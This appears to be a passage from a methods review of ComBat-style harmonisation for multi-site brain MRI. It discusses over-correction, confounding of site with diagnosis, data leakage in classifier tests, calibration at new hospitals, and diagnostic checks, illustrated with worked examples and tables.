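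In a test on 2,108 ADNI scans, ComBat and Tensor-ComBat both reduced the share of points where average thickness differed between scanners from 92% to less than 0.5%. Typical differences between the scanners' average maps were 7% smaller after the best version of Tensor-ComBat than after ComBat. A version that modelled the whole brain at once, instead of slice by slice, did no better than ComBat on this measure.

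Tensor-ComBat also improved predictions of age and Alzheimer's disease, but the correction had used both as covariates. The cognitive test scores are a fairer test because the correction had not used them. The error in predicting one dementia score a year after the first scan was 8.7% lower than with ComBat, but predictions of a word-memory score did not improve significantly. The dementia score is also closely related to the diagnosis, so it is not a fully independent test. The gain from using the brain's layout therefore looks real but modest.

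### Keeping the diagnosis in the model

Researchers must decide whether to include the diagnosis among the covariates whose effects the correction preserves. If they leave it out and one site has more patients than another, the correction may treat part of the disease effect as a site effect and remove it. If they include it, later tests can overstate the certainty of their results.

Suppose two sites scan 100 people each, and the disease has no effect on the brain. The first site has 99 patients and one control, and the second has one patient and 99 controls. A regression that removes site effects while preserving the effect of diagnosis has to estimate the difference between patients and controls within each site, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the one control at the first site and the one patient at the second. The correction then carries any error in this estimate into everybody's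 corrected values. A researcher who compares the corrected values of the 100 patients and 100 controls will greatly overestimate how precisely the difference is known.

If a share p of the people at one site are patients and a share 1 − p at the other, the true standard error is larger than the apparent one by a factor of

1 / (2 × √(p × (1 − p)))

| Patients at the two sites | True error relative to apparent error | False positives in a test at the 5% level |
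|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.0 | 5% |
| 80% and 20% | 1.25 | 12% |
| 95% and 5% | 2.3 | 39% |
| 99% and 1% | 5.0 | 70% |

ComBat's empirical Bayes step changes the exact figures, but Chen and colleagues cite studies in which ComBat also introduced false associations. Richter and colleagues found no excess of false positives, but they had assigned people to groups at random, which keeps the groups roughly balanced across scanners. For a simple comparison of groups, one remedy is to include site in the final regression instead of correcting for it separately. The regression then calculates the uncertainty correctly.

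Radua and colleagues compared 2,897 people with schizophrenia and 3,141 controls, and included diagnosis in the ComBat model. The group differences were much more statistically significant than in a conventional meta-analysis, which analyses each site separately and then averages the results. They were only slightly more significant than in a single model that included site. Radua and colleagues attribute the increase to greater statistical power. This is plausible because ComBat also equalises the spread of the measurements, and the meta-analysis had to estimate effects from small sites. But a smaller p-value can also come from overconfidence, and the comparison can't distinguish the two. For a classifier, including diagnosis also causes data leakage, as it did in Saqib and Horovitz's study of Parkinson's disease.

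### Why a failed site classifier is not proof of success

A site classifier can detect under-correction, which leaves traces of the site in the data, but not over-correction, which removes real differences between people. Wachinger and colleagues point out that replacing every measurement with a constant would make it impossible to tell which study a scan came from, but would also destroy all information about the brain.

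Even as a test for under-correction, the result depends on the classifier. Kia and colleagues could not identify the scanner after ComBat, whereas Chen and colleagues could still identify the manufacturer with an AUC of 0.66. The two studies used different data and different classifiers. Kia and colleagues used a linear classifier, which calculates a weighted sum of the measures. Once ComBat has matched the averages, that sum has the same average at every site, so a linear classifier has little left to use. The random forest used by Chen and colleagues can also detect differences in how measures vary together.

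CovBat may not remove all site effects either. Hu, Lucas and colleagues (2023), in *DeepComBat*, report that existing corrections leave substantial site effects in the relationships between measures. They developed a neural network to remove more of these effects and compared it with ComBat and CovBat on cortical thickness from 663 people in ADNI. Several kinds of classifier detected less information about the scanner after their method than after the other two.

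A site classifier can also miss differences that a simple comparison finds. In *A generalizable normative deep autoencoder for brain morphological anomaly detection*, Sampaio, Tassi and colleagues (2025) used a version of ComBat that adjusts every site to match a reference dataset, here the Human Connectome Project. They estimated the correction from healthy people and applied it to everyone, including 187 patients with bipolar disorder at seven sites. A site classifier's average F1 score fell from 95% to 23%, and the healthy groups no longer differed between sites. But the patients' cortical thickness and grey-matter volume still differed significantly between sites. The correction may have removed too little, because the scanners affected patients' scans in a way that the healthy volunteers' scans did not show. Or the sites may have recruited different kinds of patient, in which case the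 remaining difference is one that the correction should preserve.

Over-correction is harder to detect because researchers usually check for it with variables they listed as covariates to keep. Wachinger and colleagues checked age, and Chen and colleagues checked sex and Alzheimer's disease. ComBat adds the estimated effects of those variables back at the end, so those effects are the least likely to disappear. It does not add back real differences between sites that are due to unlisted variables, such as education or medication.

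ComBat can also remove real differences in spread. Bayer and colleagues note that cortical thickness varies more among older people than among younger ones. A site that scans mostly older people will therefore have a wider spread, and ComBat will shrink it as if the scanner had caused it.

A better check uses real data that were not used in the correction, such as a test score unrelated to the listed covariates or, as in Richter and colleagues' study, changes measured on a single machine. Chen and colleagues also recommend running each analysis with and without harmonisation. If an effect appears only after correction, the correction may have uncovered it or created it, and the first thing to check is the balance of patients and controls at each site.

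## Leakage, unseen sites and the design of a fair test

A classifier's test is meant to show how it would perform on a new patient, whose scan played no part in training and whose diagnosis nobody yet knows. Researchers who harmonise their data often break one or both of these conditions, which makes the classifier look better than it is.

### Fitting the correction on all the data

Test scans influence the training data when ComBat is applied to the whole dataset before it is split into training and test sets, which is the easiest way to use it. This happened in Chen and colleagues' test of CovBat. If the mean of a site's training scans is above the site's overall mean by chance, the mean of its test scans must be below it.

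Marzi and colleagues wrote a version of ComBat that learns the correction from the training part of each split and applies it unchanged to the test part. They compared it with correcting all the data at once, first on simulated cortical thickness from 36 sites. With 25 people per site, a site classifier's balanced accuracy was 0.010 after correcting all the data at once, well below the 0.028 expected from guessing. It was 0.025 when the correction was learned from the training part only. With 250 people per site, the accuracies were 0.021 and 0.027 respectively, so the leak is worse when sites are small. Marzi and colleagues note that most real sites contribute between 25 and 100 people.

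Their real scans showed the same problem. These are the balanced accuracies for identifying the site from cortical thickness:

| Group | Guessing | Uncorrected | Corrected all at once | Corrected within training folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children, 11 sites | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Adolescents, 9 sites | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Adults, 12 sites | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| All ages, 36 sites | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

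Correcting all the children's scans together made the site effect appear to be gone when some of it remained. When the correction was fitted inside the training folds, site predictions became statistically indistinguishable from guessing only for the adults' thickness measurements.

The leak made less difference to predictions of age. Across all ages, the average error was 7.35 years when the researchers fitted the correction to all the data at once and 7.55 years when they fitted it only within the training folds. In children, the leaky version was very slightly worse. However, both versions treated age as a covariate to preserve, so even when the correction was fitted only within the training folds, applying it to a test scan required the person's true age, which the model was supposed to predict.

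### Giving the correction the diagnosis

Including diagnosis as a covariate in ComBat to preserve the effect of the disease can make a difference between patients and controls look more certain than it is. If the share of patients differs between sites, this can also inflate a classifier's accuracy.

Suppose a disease has no effect on the brain, and two hospitals have identical scanners. Hospital A scans 90 patients and 10 controls, and hospital B scans 10 patients and 90 controls. Cortical thickness varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.15 mm.

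1. ComBat estimates the effect of the disease by comparing patients with controls inside each hospital. Each comparison has only 10 people on one side, so the estimate for a region will typically be wrong by about 0.035 mm. Say it comes out as a thinning of 0.035 mm.
2. Hospital A has 80 percentage points more patients, so its average should be 0.028 mm lower than B's if that estimate is right. In fact the averages are the same.
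3. ComBat puts the discrepancy down to the scanner and lowers A's measurements by 0.028 mm relative to B's.

New people scanned at the two hospitals get the same correction, so A's scans measure thinner by almost a fifth of a standard deviation. In another region, the chance error may make them measure thicker. If a simple classifier weights each measure by the difference between patients and controls in the corrected training data, its weights match the pattern of these artificial shifts exactly. With 125 independent measures, it would identify the correct hospital for 85% of new people and so get 78% of diagnoses right, even though the disease leaves no trace in the brain. Without the correction, it would have got 50% right.

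A test person's own diagnosis affects their corrected measurement when ComBat adjusts a site's spread as well as its average, because ComBat subtracts the effect of the diagnosis, rescales what is left and adds the effect back. For example, at a site where measurements are 1.25 times too spread out, controls might average 2.50 mm and patients 2.40 mm. If a control and a patient there both measure 2.50 mm, the control's value stays at 2.50 mm because it equals the control average. The patient's value is 0.10 mm above the patient average, and ComBat shrinks that difference to 0.08 mm, giving 2.48 mm. A clinic that doesn't yet know the diagnosis can't tell which of the two values to use.

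### How much of the gain was leakage

Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues, in *Impact of leakage on data harmonization in machine learning pipelines* (2026), compared leaky and leak-free corrections on data arranged in two ways. In the linked version, site was correlated with the prediction target. When the target was age, each of four sites covered a separate range, from 19–26 up to 61–79. When it was dementia or milder cognitive impairment, one ADNI site had 100 patients and 10 controls, and another had 10 patients and 100 controls. In the balanced version, every site had a similar mix of ages or diagnoses. All the tests used random splits.

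| Correction | Age error, linked (years) | Age error, balanced (years) | Dementia AUC, linked | Dementia AUC, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ComBat fitted on all data, with labels | 3.8 | 6.0 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| ComBat fitted on training data, with test labels used to correct test scans | 4.3 | 6.2 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| ComBat without labels | 15.9 | 6.0 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
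| PrettYharmonize | 4.1 | 6.3 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

In the linked data, ComBat did better than no correction only when it was given the test labels. Without any labels, it removed age-related differences along with site differences, and the model predicted the overall average age for everyone. ComBat without labels also did worse than no correction on two other tasks, lowering the AUC from 0.97 to 0.70 for predicting sex and from 0.77 to 0.57 for predicting survival in intensive-care patients with sepsis. The sepsis data were blood tests, so the problem isn't confined to imaging.

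The balanced AUC of 0.71 is probably the best guide to how well these measures detect dementia. By that standard, performance in the linked version was too high with uncorrected data and too low with label-free ComBat, though the linked and balanced versions contained different people.

PrettYharmonize, the remedy proposed by Nieto and colleagues, tries every possible label. It fits ComBat on part of the training set, using the true diagnoses, and trains a classifier on the corrected measures. It then corrects each remaining training scan twice, once as if the person were a patient and once as if they were a control, and runs the classifier on both versions. A second model learns to predict the true diagnosis from the two outputs. Test scans go through the same two corrections and then both trained models, so the method doesn't need their diagnoses.

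Nieto and colleagues first tried this on simulated data from *Removing the effects of the site in brain imaging machine-learning* (Solanes, 2023). When the data contained a real effect and no site effect, PrettYharmonize scored within about 1.5 percentage points of a random forest trained on uncorrected measures. When the data contained only a site effect, the random forest reached a balanced accuracy of 75% to 83%, and PrettYharmonize reached 52% to 59%. Nieto and colleagues call this successful removal. The improvement is large, but 59% is clearly above chance with 1,000 simulated people.

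The gains on real data are less convincing. In the linked dementia data, a model that recognised only the site would have been right for 91% of people, while PrettYharmonize's balanced accuracy was 77%. For age, the age spreads in Nieto and colleagues' 2024 preprint imply that guessing each site's average would give an error of about 3.5 years, smaller than with any of the corrections. PrettYharmonize also fits ComBat with the training labels, so it can leave the data with the kind of artificial shift seen in the two-hospital example. The people in the test set came from the same unbalanced sites, so the scores can't show whether the method preserved biological differences or site differences. Training on the linked data and testing on balanced data would have been more informative.

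In the balanced data, none of the correction methods did noticeably better than leaving the data uncorrected. Nieto and colleagues suggest that removing site effects didn't reduce the noise enough to matter, and acknowledge that harmonisation might help more with many sites or small samples.

### Calibrating at a new hospital

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Early detection of Alzheimer’s disease via multimodal MRI and machine learning*, fitted ComBat on the training data alone and then applied it to the test scans, which avoids the first leak. Their best classifier separated people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with an AUC of 0.90. But ComBat can only correct scans from sites in the data it was fitted on. At a new hospital, a measured cortical thickness of 2.40 mm could mean that the cortex is thin or that the scanner underestimates thickness, and one scan isn't enough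 to tell which.

An uncorrected shift can make a classifier useless even if it has learned real signs of disease. Nakano, Takamura and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Multi-Center Generalization of Machine Learning-Based Depression Diagnosis From Resting-State fMRI*, trained classifiers on functional connectivity from four sites with equal numbers of patients and controls. Accuracy was 73.3% when they held out one person at a time. When they held out whole sites, it was 63% at one site and 50% at the other three, because the classifier gave everyone at each of those three the same diagnosis.

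Nakano and colleagues concluded that the classifier had relied on site rather than depression. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because site did not predict diagnosis in their training data. A shift that moved everyone to one side of the cut-off would explain the 50% scores better. In a version for melancholic depression, the AUCs at the four held-out sites were 0.66, 0.50, 0.82 and 0.79, so the classifier still tended to rank patients above controls at three of them.

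They then tried calibration at a fifth site, which had 47 controls and 15 patients. They used some of the local controls to estimate the site's shift and tested the classifier on the patients and an equal number of other controls. Accuracy was 54.7% for depression in general and 71.9% for melancholic depression. The second figure is encouraging but comes from only 11 patients, whom the researchers reused in all 100 repetitions. The site's controls also averaged 24 years old, while its patients averaged 40. Nakano and colleagues adjusted for age, but controls that young are a poor basis for estimating how connectivity should look at 40, and any error in that estimate could be mistaken for an effect of depression.

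How many local controls a hospital needs depends on the purpose. An average of measurements from n people is uncertain by 1/√n standard deviations, which is 0.45 for five people, 0.22 for 20 and 0.10 for 100. *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) cites minimums of 20 people per site for diffusion MRI and 30 for PET, and found that a correction learned from a narrow age range worked poorly outside it. For brain charts, which are normative models like Kia and colleagues', the developers of one large chart say each new site needs more than 100 people.

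Xin, Gardner and colleagues (2025) report in *ComBat-Predict enhances generalizability of neuroimaging models to new sites* that far fewer people may be enough. Their method keeps the original ComBat model and estimates only the new site's shift and spread, so the hospital doesn't need the original scans. At held-out ADNI sites with 3 to 20 people, its results closely matched those of ComBat fitted on all the sites. Both methods relied on the same few people at the new site, so their agreement doesn't show that either found the scanner's true shift.

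Xin and colleagues also found that corrected measurements lay closer to a model's predictions than uncorrected ones. Part of this improvement is automatic, because they evaluated the correction on the same people they used to estimate it. With three people and no scanner effect, subtracting the group's average deviation would still reduce the typical deviation by 18%. A fair test would estimate the correction on some people from a site and evaluate it on others from the same site.

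The comparison in *Evaluating Transferability of ComBat Harmonization of Diffusion Tensor Magnetic Resonance Imaging Data* has a similar weakness. Corrections learned from one group and applied to other scans improved as the first group grew, but fitting ComBat on the whole dataset always left fewer differences between sites. Marzi and colleagues' results suggest that part of this advantage came from leakage.

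A memory clinic may have plenty of patient scans but none from healthy volunteers. Calibrating on the patients would be cheaper than recruiting volunteers, but it would remove some of the disease's effect from the data. If a disease thins the cortex by 0.2 standard deviations and 80% of the calibration group have it, the correction treats 0.16 standard deviations of thinning as a scanner effect. *Robust-ComBat* (2026) tests ways of filtering out such patients, using simulated sites where 3% to 80% of the people have a disease. Even with healthy controls, a hospital would need to repeat the calibration when it changes its scanner or settings.

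### When no method can separate site from disease

Suppose all the patients come from site A, where thickness averages 2.40 mm, and all the controls come from site B, where it averages 2.50 mm. The data give one equation:

disease effect + site effect = −0.10 mm

The −0.10 mm difference could come entirely from the disease, entirely from the site, or from a combination of the two. For example, the disease could thin the cortex by 0.20 mm while site A's scanner adds 0.10 mm to the measurement. Scanning more people makes the estimate of the difference more precise but doesn't separate the two effects. Measuring more regions doesn't separate them either, because each region adds one equation and two unknowns, its own disease effect and its own site effect.

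Software can hide this problem by returning an answer anyway. If the program includes a penalty or a prior assumption, that determines how much of the difference is attributed to site and how much to biology. Without one, the calculation fails, so Nieto and colleagues kept a few people from the rarer group at each site in their linked datasets. Having only a few such people makes it possible to estimate the two effects separately, but imprecisely, as in the two-hospital example. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025), a survey of correction methods, calls harmonisation "fundamentally ill-posed" when biological differences are unevenly distributed across sites. Real collections, such as the one in *Predicting alcohol dependence from multi‐site brain structural measures*, can come close to the extreme case.

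Scanning the same people at both sites can show how much of the difference comes from the scanners. If these travelling subjects measure 0.06 mm thinner at A than at B, the scanners account for 0.06 mm of the 0.10 mm difference. The remaining 0.04 mm still combines the effect of the disease with any other difference between the people the two sites recruit. To separate those, site A has to scan controls from the population its patients come from. A's scanner would affect those controls too, so comparing them with A's patients would remove the scanner effect without any travelling subjects.

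### What each check can detect

Several checks can reveal that a classifier relies on site. The table applies them to the two-hospital example, where the disease had no effect and a random-split test gave 78%.

| Check | Result in the example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-site-out testing | 50% balanced accuracy | Shortcuts that work at every site |
| Site-only baseline | 90% from site alone | Whether the model actually used the site |
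| Test set with equal case rates within sites | 50% | Shifts at a new site |
| Accuracy within each site | AUC of 0.5 | Shifts at a new site |
| Site classifier on the final features | 85%, up from 50% before correction | Whether the traces affect the diagnosis |

Leave-site-out testing comes closest to measuring how well a model would work at a new hospital. It can also reveal poor generalisation that other diagnostics miss. In *The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI May Be Inflated*, the regression was statistically significant and its errors showed no obvious problems, but it generalised poorly to new sites.

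However, a poor leave-site-out score is ambiguous. Goya-Maldonado and colleagues say their near-chance results for depression could mean either that site effects hid the signs of the disease or that the models could not find any. Reporting the AUC with the accuracy helps, because a good AUC with 50% accuracy points to a shifted cut-off, which local calibration might fix. Researchers also have to keep the held-out site out of the harmonisation, or say exactly which of its scans they used.

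The site-only baseline that Sen and colleagues used for ADHD and autism is very easy to compute, since it needs only the number of patients and controls at each site. A classifier can beat this baseline without being useful, by combining a strong site shortcut with a weak sign of disease.

Equalising the case rates across sites tests more directly whether a model relies on site, but it means leaving some people out of the data. It can also miss a shortcut within a site, such as one based on the different X-ray machines in two of Mount Sinai's departments.

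Measuring accuracy within each site avoids discarding people, except those from sites that have only patients or only controls. Solanes, Palau and colleagues (2021) argue in *Biased accuracy in multisite machine-learning studies due to incomplete removal* that this is necessary even after harmonisation. In simulations and real MRI data, they removed site effects from both the training and test sets, but accuracy was still inflated, or occasionally too low, unless they also accounted for site when calculating it.

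*Estimation of Accuracy in Multisite Machine-Learning Models*, a software manual (Radua, 2024), includes an example with two sites of 200 people each. The true values and the predictions are both two standard deviations higher at the second site and are otherwise unrelated. Pooling the sites gives a correlation of about 0.5, although the correlation within each site is zero. The software can adjust for site, or calculate accuracy at each site and then average the results. By default, it ignores sites with fewer than 10 people, where an estimate would mean little.

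A site classifier is the least direct of these checks, and its result depends heavily on how researchers train it. Islam and colleagues tested methods that alter scans from 16 ABIDE sites to look like those from NYU. Many researchers train a site classifier on the original scans and apply it, unchanged, to the altered ones. After one method, CycleGAN, the balanced accuracy of such classifiers ranged from 0.13 to 0.59 depending only on the random starting point of their training. Blurring the scans lowered it to 0.07, about chance, without making the scans any more like NYU's.

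The unchanged classifier may fail only because the altered images differ from those it was trained on. After another method, HACA3, it scored 0.25, but a new classifier trained on the altered scans scored 0.75. Islam and colleagues therefore recommend retraining the site classifier after harmonisation. They also warn against treating a high score as proof that harmonisation failed. The site could be identified from the outline of the head alone with a balanced accuracy of 0.73 to 0.86, and correcting the scanner's contrast should not change the shape of the head.
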